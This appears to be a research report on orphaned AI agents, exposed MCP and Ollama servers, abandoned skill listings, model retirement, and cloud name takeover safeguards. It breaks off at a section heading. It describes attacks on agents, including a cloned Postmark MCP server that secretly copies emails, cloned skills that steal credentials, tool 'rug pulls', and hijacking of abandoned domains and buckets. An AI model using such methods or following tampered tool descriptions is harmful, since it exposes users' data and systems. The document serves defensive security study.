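Manifold Security found that web addresses in agent skills were being actively abused. Programmers often write a made-up address into an example, expecting users to replace it with their own, but somebody may own the domain. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub contained such domains, which were sending some visitors to scams. The skills' developers had not abandoned these domains, because they had never owned them, but an agent that followed the example literally would still contact a scammer's site, as it would after a takeover.

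Criminals have attacked users of agent components more directly by publishing imitations. One attacker copied the code of an MCP server for the email service Postmark, added a line that sent the attacker a copy of every email, and published it on npm under the same name, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. Others cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these clones reached 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. By comparison, the most popular hijackable skill that Holzbauer and colleagues found had 2,032 downloads.

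That difference may explain why attacks through abandoned components are hard to find. A criminal who can publish a convincing copy today has little reason to search for an old name with a few dozen users. If registries get better at rejecting copies, abandoned names will become more attractive because they come with a listing people already trust.

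## What becomes of an agent that nobody looks after?

To count orphaned agents, a researcher would need to know that an agent still runs or holds access and that nobody is responsible for it. An internet scan can find running agents and tool servers, but it can't show whether anyone is still responsible for them. Security companies can look inside their customers' systems, but they sell products for finding forgotten agents and don't always explain how they counted.

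### What security companies report

In March 2026, Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reported that nobody had used 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" since their creation, although their access remained active. These are assistants that employees build on platforms such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot and connect to company systems. The data come from customers of Token Security, which sells software for finding agents and controlling their access. Neither the report nor the company's blog post announcing it, *Introducing The Agentic Pulse* (2026), gives the number of customers or chatbots, or explains how the company determined that the chatbots were unused.

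Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, called the result "orphaned access" in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026). But an unused chatbot is not necessarily orphaned, since its creator may still work at the company and remember it, or may have built it only last week. The report mentions that some inactive chatbots have no owner, but not how many.

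A chatbot of this kind also does nothing until somebody types a request, but the wrong person could type one. According to Token Security, 28.8% of agentic chatbots are open to everyone in the organisation, and 51% of the actions they take in outside systems rely on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. If a sales manager once gave a chatbot an administrator's key to the customer database, any colleague who finds the chatbot can use that key through it.

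The shop's returns agent belongs to a different group, which Token Security calls production agents. These run in the cloud under their own accounts, and a schedule or an incoming message can start them. They are the most likely to keep acting after everyone has forgotten them, but Token Security's report doesn't estimate how many are dormant or have no owner.

Of the agents Token Security found, 68.6% were local agents, which run on an employee's computer and use the employee's own account. Closing that account when the employee leaves should cut off much of the agent's access. But companies don't always close accounts. The Hacker News' *Agent AI Is Coming. Are You Ready?* (2026) reports a security vendor's finding that 40% of accounts in company systems no longer had an authorised user. That figure covers all kinds of accounts, so it can't be used as an estimate for agents.

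Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance, a non-profit, ran it and analysed the answers. 82% of respondents said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, so the title is not quite accurate. An agent unknown to the security team may also have an attentive owner in another department.

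Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. This figure is more relevant to orphaning, because a company without a process depends on somebody remembering to shut the agent down. But it doesn't show how many agents are affected, since a company without a formal process may have a few agents or thousands.

### How long exposed servers last

Independent researchers have mostly studied the servers that agents use, because these often accept requests from anyone on the internet. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for public MCP servers four times in July 2026, sending each candidate the protocol's opening message and checking the reply. On 21 July, 464 servers replied correctly. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer did.

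Padilla infers that many of these servers were temporary, such as previews of unfinished software, automated tests or programs on developers' laptops. The scans can't confirm this, since a sleeping laptop or a restarting server looks the same as one its owner has deleted. The first scan, which used fewer sources, confirmed 72 servers, and the others confirmed 140, 464 and 296. About 150 servers from the first two scans appeared in neither of the last two, so either turnover was very fast or each scan reached a different part of the internet.

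The servers Padilla confirmed were also a small part of the total. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 12,520 public MCP services on 28 April 2026 in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Three days later, Padilla's search of Censys data returned about 21,000 results.

Even a perfectly reliable turnover figure would not measure orphaning, because owners may have properly shut down the servers that vanished and may still check the remaining ones every day. While reporting security flaws, Padilla did encounter a few orphaned servers that had stayed online after their maintainers abandoned the code, but the study doesn't give the exact number.

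Dangerous servers also seemed to last longer. Padilla rated 41 of the 464 servers as critical, a category that included those that let anyone run commands on them. Only nine of the 41 (22%) had disappeared three days later. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but the result is a reason not to assume that quick turnover will remove the worst cases.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 offered their tools without any login. In a random sample of those 3,233, most were tests or demonstrations. People easily forget such servers, but the researchers did not establish how many no longer had an owner. One server in the sample was a company's internal customer database, open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records.

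### A year of daily scans

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) followed exposed servers for much longer in *Ollama in the Wild*. Ollama is a program that lets people run language models on their own machines, and it has no built-in login. The researchers scanned the internet for Ollama servers on all but three days from February 2025 to February 2026 and found them at 152,137 addresses.

Most of these addresses were short-lived. About 26% appeared on a single day, and the median was five days. Only 10.3% appeared on at least 90 days and 4.4% on at least 180.

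But long-lived servers make up a much larger share of what is online at any moment, because they turn up in scan after scan. The researchers saw about 13,250 servers on an average day, and only about 110 of those were at addresses they saw just once. Addresses that appeared on at least 90 days account for at least 40% of all sightings. Someone looking for neglected servers today will therefore find many that have been there for months, even though most servers disappear quickly.

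The study also provides a rough check on Padilla's result. About 6% of the exposed Ollama servers disappeared from one day to the next, and at that rate at most 17% would disappear over three days. MCP servers may well be more temporary than model servers, but Padilla's figure of 41.6% is high enough to suggest that some of the missing servers were only briefly unreachable.

To see whether anyone maintained the servers, Xu and colleagues chose five security fixes and, for each one, looked for addresses running a version without it. By the end of the study, depending on the fix, 0.43% to 2.90% of those addresses had upgraded, 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest still ran an old version. The most common version over the year dated from 2024.

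Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring neglect. But it counts addresses, not owners, so if an owner upgraded a server and moved it to a new address, it would count as a disappearance. A server that nobody upgrades may still be in daily use. And Ollama only supplies a language model, which an agent may or may not be using.

### The OpenClaw skill registry after its boom

The AI assistant OpenClaw became very popular in early 2026. Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* counted more than 30,000 copies exposed to the internet between 27 January and 8 February. That was a single count during the boom, so it can't show how many owners later lost interest.

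*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examines ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry, after the boom. Listings rose from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June, and 63% of the June listings dated from March and April. By May, new listings had fallen to a fraction of their March peak. In June, 77.86% of listings had no stars and no comments.

Stars and comments come from users, so that figure doesn't measure how many skills their maintainers have abandoned. An author may update a skill every week without anyone giving it a star. The median listing had 515 downloads, so many skills evidently reached people or programs that left no feedback. Most of the listings were also only two or three months old, which is early to call them abandoned.

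Three weeks later, 97.54% of the June listings were still in the registry, but a listing can stay there without an active author. Xiong and Zhang warn that a listing's presence does not mean that anyone maintains the skill. Nearly every listing also named an owner, which shows who published the skill but not whether that person still answers messages.

The researchers tried to predict which skills would remain listed from simple features such as downloads, stars and number of versions, but none was a reliable predictor. Skills with more downloads were more likely to remain listed in the full June group but less likely among those created by March. A registry that wanted to find abandoned skills would therefore probably need to contact their authors or examine the skills themselves.

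### When the model changes or disappears

An unattended agent may start to behave differently even if nobody edits its code. This *drift* comes from changes in its model, tools, data or surroundings.

An agent's program names a model in every request. If the name refers to one fixed version, the requests fail once the provider retires that version. If the name is an alias, the provider can point it to a newer version. The requests then keep working, but a different model answers them, using the same instructions, tools and keys.

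Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, documentation from October 2025, described aliases that moved to the newest version of a model, typically within a week of its release. Anthropic recommended fixed versions for finished products to keep their behavior consistent. It has since stopped using moving aliases for new models. According to its current documentation, even a name without a date refers to one unchanging version from Claude 4.6 onwards. Aliases for older models can move only between dated versions of the same release, such as Sonnet 4.5, and they stop working when that release is retired.

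| Name in the agent's settings | What the name stands for | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | One fixed version | They have failed since 30 November 2026 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest dated version of Sonnet 4.5 | They have failed since 30 November 2026 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One fixed version | They succeed until at least 17 February 2027 |

An alias therefore keeps an unattended agent running only as long as the provider points the alias to a model still in service. Switching models can also affect the agent's safety. In Li and Gao's tests, GPT-4o resisted harmful tool descriptions more often than the other models did. Two versions of one company's model may differ less than the models in those tests.

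### Retirement as an unplanned stop

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Once the model is retired, API requests for it fail. Claude Opus 4.1 retired on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name, and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. An agent built on a recent Anthropic model may stop working after little more than a year if nobody updates it.

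Model retirement dates and warnings vary between platforms. Anthropic emails customers using the model through its own API, but Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own schedules. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, normally sends its first email only 14 days ahead, though it may adjust the timing for models from other companies. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, from the office automation service Make, warned users that existing workflows with Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail when they next ran. If the person who built a workflow has left, such a warning may not reach anyone who knows what the workflow does.

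This stop is useful for an agent that should have ended long ago, because the agent can no longer decide to issue a refund. But only the model is gone, so the shop's nightly schedule and payment key would still work, and any other program that could reach the MCP server could still use its refund tool.

The stop may also be temporary, because a colleague who sees the error can enter the name of a newer model without asking whether the agent should still exist. The agent then resumes with its old instructions and permissions, and a model that nobody has tested with them. The colleague may have to change some settings too, because Anthropic's newer models reject some older ones, such as a custom "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary. The failure is a good moment to find out who owns the agent. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model before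 a model's retirement, and they may find agents there that they had forgotten.

Agents that run on their own copy of a model can't be stopped this way, because no provider can retire that copy. Xu and colleagues found the model names llama3:latest and mistral:latest somewhere on the internet on 360 of the 362 days. Anyone who can reach an exposed Ollama server may also be able to delete its models and create others, so a stranger could in principle put a different model under the name an agent uses.

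### Tools, memory and permissions

The operator of an MCP server may change its tools for harmless reasons, such as to add an option for looking up orders. In what security researchers call a *rug pull*, the operator gets users to accept a harmless tool and then changes what it does.

Padilla tested for rug pulls by requesting a server's list of tools, waiting 30 seconds or running one of the tools, and requesting the list again. If a tool's name or format had changed without a notification, the test flagged the server. Padilla reports problems with tool definitions at 47 of 414 servers, but this total also includes harmful instructions present from the start. A 30-second test also can't show how often tools change over the months an agent might go unattended.

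Memory causes the opposite problem, because it stays the same while the business changes. Suppose the returns agent saved a note that customers have 30 days to return an item, and the shop later shortens this to 14. Staff would hear about the new rule, but the agent may go on approving returns after three weeks unless somebody corrects the note or the agent checks the current policy each time. *Authorization Architectures* points out that sub-agents may have separate memories and credentials, so correcting the main agent's note might not correct theirs.

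An agent can also gain permissions over time. Token Security writes that access tends to accumulate as users add connections and relax approvals, and that companies rarely review it. Its only evidence is figures from a single point in time, such as 15.9% of local agents using four or more MCP servers, so it can't show whether access grew.

Users stop adding connections to an agent once they have forgotten it, so any later increase in what it can do must come from elsewhere, such as a new function on a tool server. The agent may also share an account with other programs. If the shop let the returns agent's payment account issue gift cards because another program needed to, the forgotten agent would get that permission too, and could use it as soon as one of its tools supported issuing them.

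## Which changes by cloud providers and registries reduced takeovers?

Cloud providers and registries have introduced several safeguards against takeovers, such as adding random characters to names or refusing to release popular names. No published study appears to have counted takeovers before and after any of these changes, so nobody knows how many they prevented. There is some weaker evidence that most of the safeguards help, and for a few it is fairly persuasive.

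### How strong is the evidence?

The most convincing evidence that a rule change reduced takeovers would be counts from the same service, made the same way before and after the provider changed the rule. A comparison between services with different rules is weaker, because the services may also differ in their customers or prices. A simulation only shows what would happen if its assumptions were true. A recommendation involves no measurement, even if it comes from the company that built the safeguard.

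Providers also publish counts of how often a safeguard was triggered. These counts show that the safeguard is running, but not how many takeovers it prevented.

Zahan and colleagues found 8,494 npm packages exposed by expired email domains in 2021, and Schmidt and colleagues found none in 2026. The difference doesn't show that npm has become safer, because the earlier study covered 1.63 million packages and the later one covered only packages inside iPhone apps.

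Recommendations can also be wrong. Silent Push advises domain owners to publish CAA records, which list the companies allowed to issue certificates for a domain. Frieß and colleagues found that few owners of hijacked domains had restricted certificates this way. Of those who had, about half still had hijacked subdomains with valid certificates. A hijacker can get a certificate by opening an account with one of the permitted companies.

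Some safeguards have an effect on the names they cover that is clear from the rule itself. For example, if a provider never lets anyone else register a name, nobody can take it over by registering it. The open question is how many names have that protection.

| Measure | Strongest evidence that it reduces takeovers |
|---|---|
| Names containing characters that the provider assigns | Comparison between services |
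| Proof of domain ownership | One security company's count of protected names |
| Temporary holds on released names | Calculation from a model |
| New rules for assigning numeric addresses | Simulation |
| PyPI's checks for expired email domains | Count of email addresses affected |
| GitHub's retirement of popular project names | Researchers' tests of which names GitHub refused |
| Amazon's account-specific bucket names | Amazon's description of the rule |

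### Random names

In the shop example, a stranger could take over the returns page because anyone could create an Azure app called shop-returns. Azure now offers web addresses such as contoso-a6gqaeashthkhkeu.eastus-01.azurewebsites.net, in which the customer chooses the first part and Azure adds a 16-character string. Azure will not give the same string to another organisation, so a stranger who created an app called shop-returns would get a different address, and the shop's forgotten record would lead nowhere. This works even though anyone can read the string in the DNS record.

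Random characters that customers add themselves do much less to prevent takeovers. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* suggests adding a long random identifier to a bucket's name so that others can't predict it. But once the owner has deleted an ordinary bucket, a stranger who finds an old link can copy the whole name from it, including the identifier, and reuse it.

The best evidence for provider-assigned names comes from Frieß and colleagues, who found hijacks only where customers had chosen the name. They found none on Google Cloud, which they attribute to Google assigning random subdomains.

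Another possible explanation for the Google result is that Google Cloud was a small part of the sample. The researchers monitored twelve groups of cloud services, and none of the four groups without hijacks had more than 20,389 of the 3.1 million names. At the average rate, even the smallest of the four would have had about 70 hijacks, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. But hijackers work in campaigns, and those who have already automated takeovers on Azure may see little reason to do the same for a service with fewer targets.

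Google doesn't assign random names everywhere. CYFIRMA's *DEAD INFRASTRUCTURE HIJACKING* (2026), a security company's assessment, notes that Google Cloud storage buckets still share a single worldwide pool of names and lack a protection like the one Amazon has introduced. Random names therefore can't fully explain why the researchers found no hijacks on Google Cloud.

A comparison within Azure avoids most of these problems because the provider and the type of resource were the same in both cases. Frieß and colleagues counted 1,965 hijacks of names that customers had chosen for virtual machines, and no hijacks of numeric addresses, which Azure assigns at random. The paper doesn't report how many abandoned records of each type were available to hijackers, and its method would have missed hijackers who only recorded incoming data. This is still good evidence that hijackers who work in bulk prefer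 names they can type in.

Random assignment works by making a takeover more expensive, and the added cost depends on the number of possible names. An attacker can cycle through a pool of numeric addresses, as Intruder's researchers did for about $3 per name. Nobody can do that with 16-character strings, so Azure's new names should protect better than the random addresses in the comparison.

Azure introduced the new names too late for Frieß and colleagues to measure their effect. It made them generally available for web apps in November 2024 (Lin, 2024, *Secure Unique Default Hostnames*) and for Functions and Logic Apps in January 2026 (Lin, 2026, *Secure Unique Default Hostnames Now GA for Functions and Logic Apps*).

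Customers can choose this option only when they create an app. Microsoft advises owners of existing apps to copy each one to a new app with a protected name. The old name remains unprotected, and deleting the original app will eventually release its name.

### Proof of domain ownership

A provider can also ask for proof that a customer controls a domain before it sends that domain's visitors to the customer's app. On Azure, the domain owner publishes a code in a TXT record, a DNS record that holds text. While the record exists, another Azure customer can connect the domain to an app only if they can add their own code to the owner's DNS.

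This check protects only the owner's domain. Microsoft explains that a stranger can still create an app with the abandoned name but can't receive the domain's visitors. A program that had saved the app's azurewebsites.net address would still reach the stranger's app, because it never uses the owner's domain. The order of clean-up also matters, because an engineer who deletes the TXT record but forgets the CNAME record leaves the domain open to takeover.

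The evidence that ownership checks work is thin. Providers' safeguards stopped Silent Push from claiming about 5,000 abandoned subdomains it had found, but the firm says only that ownership checks "could" have protected them. It also found services that still connect a customer's domain without checking who owns it, ten years after Liu and colleagues described the problem. It used one of these services, a publishing platform called Paperturn, to take over the pharmaceutical company's subdomain.

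Safeguards also vary within a single provider. Two of Silent Push's other three demonstrations, at the federal agency and the French bank, used abandoned names in Azure's storage service. A company that has protected its Azure web apps can't assume its Azure storage is safe.

Azure also offers *alias records*, which become empty automatically when the owner deletes the resource they point to. They work for only four types of resource, which don't include web apps. Two of the four, Traffic Manager and Azure's content delivery network, accounted for 2,298 of the hijacks that Frieß and colleagues found, while names ending in azurewebsites.net, the default domain for Azure web apps, accounted for 6,288.

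### Name holds

Azure also reserves the names of deleted web apps for a time. During this period, only accounts in the organisation that deleted the app can reuse its name, and afterwards anyone can. Microsoft announced in *Name Reservation on App Service for Web Apps and App Service Environment* (Schackow, 2022) that the reservation would take effect between mid-November and mid-December 2022. Customers don't have to switch it on.

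Microsoft calls the hold "lengthy" but doesn't say how long it lasts. Customers who commented on the announcement estimated between a week and a month. Several disliked the hold. One wanted to move about 20 apps to a different organisation's account but could not keep the apps' names, and others asked for a way to end the hold early or transfer it. Schackow replied that the length was fixed.

Frieß and colleagues were monitoring Azure names throughout this change, so they may have the data to compare hijacks before and after it, but their paper doesn't break hijacks down by both service and month. The total number of names under hijackers' control kept rising into 2023. This doesn't show that the hold failed, because the total includes other services, hijacks that began earlier and names that were already free.

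How much a hold helps depends on how long stale references survive. Pauley, Domico and colleagues modeled this in *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (2025). They assume that when a customer gives up a numeric address after *d* days and leaves a stale reference behind, the time until somebody removes the reference follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *d* days. They reason that companies often manage short-lived servers with automatic tools that update settings frequently, while people set up long-lived servers by hand and seldom return to the settings.

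Under this assumption, the share of stale references that remain after a hold of *q* days is exp(−*q*/*d*). GitHub holds the name of a deleted account for 90 days. If the same hold applied to servers, about 5% of the stale references would remain for a server that had run for 30 days (exp(−90/30)), and about 78% for one that had run for a year (exp(−90/365)).

| Time the resource was in use | References left after 30 days | After 90 days | After one year |
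|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| One year | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| Five years | 98% | 95% | 82% |

These are shares of the stale references, not of all the resources that customers release. Pauley and colleagues assume in their simulations that one release in ten leaves a stale reference. On that assumption, about 0.5% of the 30-day servers and 8% of the one-year servers would still have a stale reference when a 90-day hold ended.

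An exponential distribution is also memoryless, so a reference that has survived the hold is no closer to removal than it was at the start. A reference to a server that ran for a year will last another year on average. A hold has to last about three times as long as the resource was in use to reduce the share of remaining references to 5%. A fixed hold of a few weeks is therefore least effective for long-running services, which have had the most time to collect callers.

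The researchers built this model for IP addresses, and applying it to names is an extrapolation. They checked it against three years of web requests that reached their cloud servers but were meant for earlier users of the addresses. The time over which they kept seeing each stale reference fitted an exponential distribution. The percentages in the table depend on the mean of that distribution matching the time a customer had kept the address. The researchers could not check this, because only cloud providers have those records.

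References to names may last longer than the model predicts, because people copy names into scripts and instructions that the owner never sees. watchTowr still received requests for a compiler more than nine years after the compiler's project removed the link from its documentation. The model is more useful for comparing holds than for predicting how many references will remain.

Providers have too few numeric addresses to hold each one for years, so they have to reuse them. Names are much more plentiful, so a provider can hold one permanently at very little cost. The inconvenience falls on people who want that name, like the customers who complained to Microsoft.

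### Assigning numeric addresses

If a provider can't keep an address out of use for long, it can still choose who gets it next. Large clouds assign free addresses more or less at random, and Amazon waits only about 30 minutes before reusing one. Pauley and colleagues propose a different rule, which they call *IP scan segmentation*:

1. The provider records how long each customer keeps addresses on average. New customers start at zero.
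2. When a customer releases an address, the provider gives it a protection period in proportion to how long the customer had it.
3. When a customer asks for an address, the provider first looks for a free one that the same customer used before.
4. If there is none, the provider chooses the address whose remaining protection best matches the customer's average.

Suppose an address is protected for as long as the last customer kept it. An address used for 100 days would then be protected for 100 days. Someone who keeps addresses for only ten minutes would get one whose protection had almost run out. An attacker searching the pool has to release addresses quickly to keep costs down, so they would mostly receive addresses that other short-term users had given up.

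The researchers tested the rule in a simulated cloud against an attacker with an unlimited number of accounts. After 180 simulated days of ordinary use, the attacker searched the pool for 30 days, keeping each address for ten minutes. They measured the attacker's success as the share of requests that produced a new address with a stale reference. Segmentation reduced this share by 83.8% compared with the random assignment that providers use now. An earlier, simpler proposal, which only gives customers their own old addresses back where possible, reduced it by 46.0%. It worked about as well as segmentation against an attacker with one account, but became less effective once the attacker had more than about 20.

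An 83.8% reduction means an attacker needs about six times as many requests for each find. This would make a broad search much less attractive, though it might not stop someone who can search for a few dollars. The simulation also didn't test an attacker who wants one particular address.

More fundamentally, the simulation can't test the assumption behind the rule. The rule protects addresses that customers kept for a long time because stale references to them should last longer, and the simulation creates stale references that behave this way. It can therefore show only that the rule works if the assumption is right.

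The researchers also ran the rules on records of 24 million computing jobs in Google's data centres, and segmentation again performed best. These records provided realistic patterns of use, but the stale references still came from the model. In this test, an attacker did better reusing accounts that already had a short history than constantly opening new ones.

The rule would also disadvantage honest newcomers. Because they have no history, they would receive more of the addresses that attackers had recently used, some of which other services may have blocked for spam or other abuse.

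No major cloud provider had adopted segmentation when the paper appeared. One processor core could assign addresses much faster than the largest cloud regions need, so speed was not the obstacle. Pauley and colleagues suggest that providers may hesitate to take responsibility for settings their customers forgot, because customers could then blame them if the protection failed. Segmentation would mainly help against strangers who collect data sent to old numeric addresses. It might not do much to prevent the mass hijacking that researchers have observed, which used chosen names instead.

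### Expired email domains at PyPI

PyPI has addressed the method that an attacker used to take over ctx. The registry now checks daily whether the domains in its users' email addresses are expiring, according to PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025). When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI stops treating email addresses at that domain as verified and stops sending password resets to them. This usually happens about 35 days before a stranger can register the domain.

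PyPI withdrew verification from more than 1,800 email addresses between early June and mid-August 2025. About 1,500 of these had built up over the years and were caught in the first batch, so the checks found roughly four new cases a day after that.

These figures don't show how many takeovers the checks prevented. Perhaps nobody tried to buy most of the domains, and some of the accounts had other protection. PyPI has required two-factor authentication since the start of 2024, so anyone who has used an account since then has it. An attacker who bought the domain for one of those accounts would also need the second factor, or would have to persuade PyPI's staff to restore access.

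The checks matter most for older accounts that nobody uses, such as the ctx account. If PyPI had been running the same checks when the ctx owner's domain expired in 2016, the attacker could not have reset the password through that address. The checks therefore address an attack that has happened, though one case can't establish how often they will help.

PyPI can't detect when a domain changes owners without expiring, and assumes both parties agreed to the transfer. The timetable also comes from ICANN's rules for generic domains such as .com, so the checks may have less time to work for national domains with different rules. Honest owners who forget to renew a domain can also lose access, because they can no longer reset their password through it. PyPI advises users with a private domain to add a second email address from a large provider such as Gmail.

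These checks don't protect deleted packages, whose names PyPI releases without a hold. JFrog, a private company, has temporarily protected a few dozen popular names with placeholders, but a hold by PyPI could cover every deleted name automatically.

### Popular project names at GitHub

GitHub permanently retires the addresses of projects that were in heavy use just before their owner left. It does the same for any public project that provides a component listed in its marketplace, however few people use it.

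In tests by Schmidt and colleagues, this rule protected 21% of the abandoned addresses behind popular CocoaPods packages and 77% of those behind dependencies of popular Go projects. These results are better evidence than a provider's own description because the researchers checked what GitHub would actually allow.

A registry would probably protect more of the names that still have callers if it counted a project's busiest week instead of its last one, or the number of other projects that depend on it.

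The rule also retires only the combination of account name and project name. A stranger can still register the old account name and publish other projects under it, which may be enough to impersonate the former owner.

*GitHub Shouldn't Allow Username Reuse*, a post on the Donat Studios blog, proposed giving each project a permanent link that doesn't depend on its owner's name. A program using that link would keep requesting the original project, or get an error if the project no longer existed, even if someone else took the account name. But existing programs would have to be updated to use the new links, and nobody updates the programs most at risk.

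### Account-specific buckets at Amazon

Since March 2026, Amazon S3 customers have been able to create buckets with names that only their account can use. Each name ends with the account number, the region and "an", as in amzn-s3-demo-bucket-111122223333-us-west-2-an. AWS states that no other account can ever create a bucket with the same name, even after the owner deletes the original bucket.

This is close to what watchTowr's chief executive had asked for, but it applies only to new buckets whose owners choose it. By default, S3 still creates buckets in the shared pool, where anyone can reuse a bucket's name after it is deleted. A company can set a policy that stops its employees from creating buckets there. CYFIRMA calls the new names the most significant structural improvement so far, but doesn't say how many customers use them.

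Owners can't rename existing buckets, so AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* describes how to copy the files to a new bucket, update every reference and watch the old bucket until requests stop. It suggests waiting another 14 days before deleting the old bucket, but adds that the safest choice is to keep it indefinitely, even if it is empty. A program that runs once a month might not send a request in those 14 days. While the owner keeps the empty bucket, no one else can take its name, and any program that still requests a file from it will get an error instead of a stranger's file.

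The new names don't protect buckets that their owners have already deleted. Amazon blocked the specific names that watchTowr had found, but anyone who finds an old link to another deleted bucket can still take it over by creating a bucket with the same name.

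## Did inventories, clean-up and warnings reduce orphaning?

Most of the providers' safeguards protect new names, so owners still have to find and remove old references themselves. The usual advice is to keep an inventory, delete a service's records along with the service, and watch for signs of a takeover. Hardly anyone has measured whether this works. The best figures come from the UK government and from controlled experiments with emailed warnings. The UK government now gets faults in public bodies' domains fixed much sooner than before. In the experiments, most people who received a warning did nothing.

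### Checking who owns the target

An administrator looking for dangling DNS records can test whether each record's target still responds, or check whether the organisation still owns it. Suppose the shop tests returns.shop.example some time after deleting its app. One of three things will happen:

- The app's name no longer exists in DNS, and the lookup fails. The test finds the dangling record.
- The cloud provider's shared server answers with an error page. The test finds the record only if it recognises that provider's error page.
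- A stranger has already created an app under the old name, and an ordinary page appears. The record passes the test.

The ownership check gives the right answer in all three cases, because shop-returns is missing from the list of apps in the shop's own cloud account. DNSAI's *Dangling DNS Records* therefore recommends checking ownership first and using a test of the target only as supporting evidence. (DNSAI offers a tool for listing such records.) The best-known public list of providers' error pages carries a warning that it may be inaccurate.

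Official advice doesn't always follow this order. For stale CNAME records, UK Government Security tells administrators to follow the chain of aliases to its end and check whether the last name exists. That test alone would miss a name that still resolves to an error page or a stranger's app.

To check ownership, an organisation needs complete lists of its DNS records, which its DNS provider can export, and of what it runs in every cloud account. Microsoft has a script that compares the two lists for nine types of Azure resource. If the second list omits a department's cloud account, that department's working services will look abandoned. Neither list includes other people's references to the organisation's domains and cloud resources.

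The reasoning for ownership checks is sound, but DNSAI doesn't report how many more stale records they find, and no published study appears to have tested both methods on the same domains.

### Audits of US government agencies

In January 2019, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to audit their DNS after attackers had used stolen passwords to redirect websites and email in several countries. *Emergency Directive 19-01* gave the agencies ten business days to check that every public record pointed to the intended destination and to report any that did not.

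Those reports could have shown how many records were out of date, but CISA does not seem to have published a count. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC’s Actions to Mitigate the Risk of Domain Name System Infrastructure Tampering* (2019) examines how the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, carried out the order. Its staff reviewed all 178 of its public DNS records on time, and the auditors watched them repeat the check for two. The audit found that the FDIC had complied, but doesn't mention whether any of the records were stale. It also found that the FDIC's report to CISA had left out one of the 38 accounts that could change DNS records, even though the list was short and made under close supervision.

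The directive also targeted tampering. A hurried reviewer could approve a record that points to a server the agency gave up years ago, because it still points where someone once intended. Two months after the order, a government official quoted in Nextgov's *Federal networks escaped harm in DNS tampering campaign, official says* (2019) said that only a handful of agencies had not finished, mostly because outside DNS providers made it hard to add a second login step. CISA closed the directive in January 2026. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* reports that CISA had determined that the directive had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete.

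Ten months later, Intruder took over five subdomains of the US Treasury, one of the departments the directive had covered. Agencies keep closing servers after an audit, so the records may have become stale long after 2019, in which case the audit could not have caught them.

Since April 2023, CISA's later rules have required federal agencies to run an automated search for the equipment and services on their networks every seven days, as SecurityWeek reported. Such a search can find a forgotten server that is still running, but it is less suited to finding a dangling record, because the record's target no longer belongs to the agency. CISA's *Implementation Guidance Binding Operational Directive 23-01* also excludes short-lived assets such as containers, and software services that another company manages. Many AI agents run in one or the other, so an agency could follow the rule and still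 have no list of its agents. There appear to be no published figures on how many orphaned systems the weekly searches have found or removed.

### The UK's monitoring service

The UK government has published before-and-after figures. Its domains team had found that detecting faults was the easier part of its job. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How our Domains Data Sharing beta aims to reduce domain vulnerabilities* (2024) describes interviews with people who manage public bodies' domains. Many organisations did not know which domains they had or who controlled them, and finding the person who could fix a fault sometimes took longer than fixing it.

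The government now runs a central service that scans about 6,000 public bodies, alerts the right people, explains how to fix each problem and tracks it until it is fixed. The service asks the bodies for their own lists of domains and subdomains because, according to the Government Digital Service, the owner is the most accurate source. The same team tries to make sure every .gov.uk name is registered to a role-based account, so that the organisation keeps control of the name when an employee leaves.

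The results are in the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, a press release from February 2026:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a domain-related fault | 50 days | 8 days |
| Median time to fix other security faults | 53 days | 32 days |
| Critical domain-related faults still open | Not given | 75% fewer |

These are the strongest figures for any practice in this section, but they don't isolate the service's effect on abandoned names. "Domain-related" covers many kinds of fault, and the release doesn't give a separate number for dangling records. There was also no control group. Fix times for other faults fell by 40% too, which might reflect a general improvement across government. But the service had begun to cover those faults, so they can't serve as a comparison.

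The press release is inconsistent about what the times measure. Its main text describes faults that could go "unnoticed for nearly 2 months", but according to its notes, the time is counted from when the organisation receives an alert. The notes are more specific, and if they are right, the figures measure how quickly organisations act after an alert, not how long the fault existed before it. The smaller backlog suggests that the faster times don't come only from fixing the easy cases. But the service still resolves about 400 faults a month, so organisations evidently keep producing new ones.

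In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Nick Woodcraft, who runs the service, described how it deals with organisations. When his team reported 15 problems at once, people became defensive, so the team started reporting a few at a time. Instead of explaining DNS, it tells local councils that they could lose their websites. It also has staff who keep working with an organisation until the problem is fixed. The team introduced these changes without testing them separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

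### Experiments with warnings

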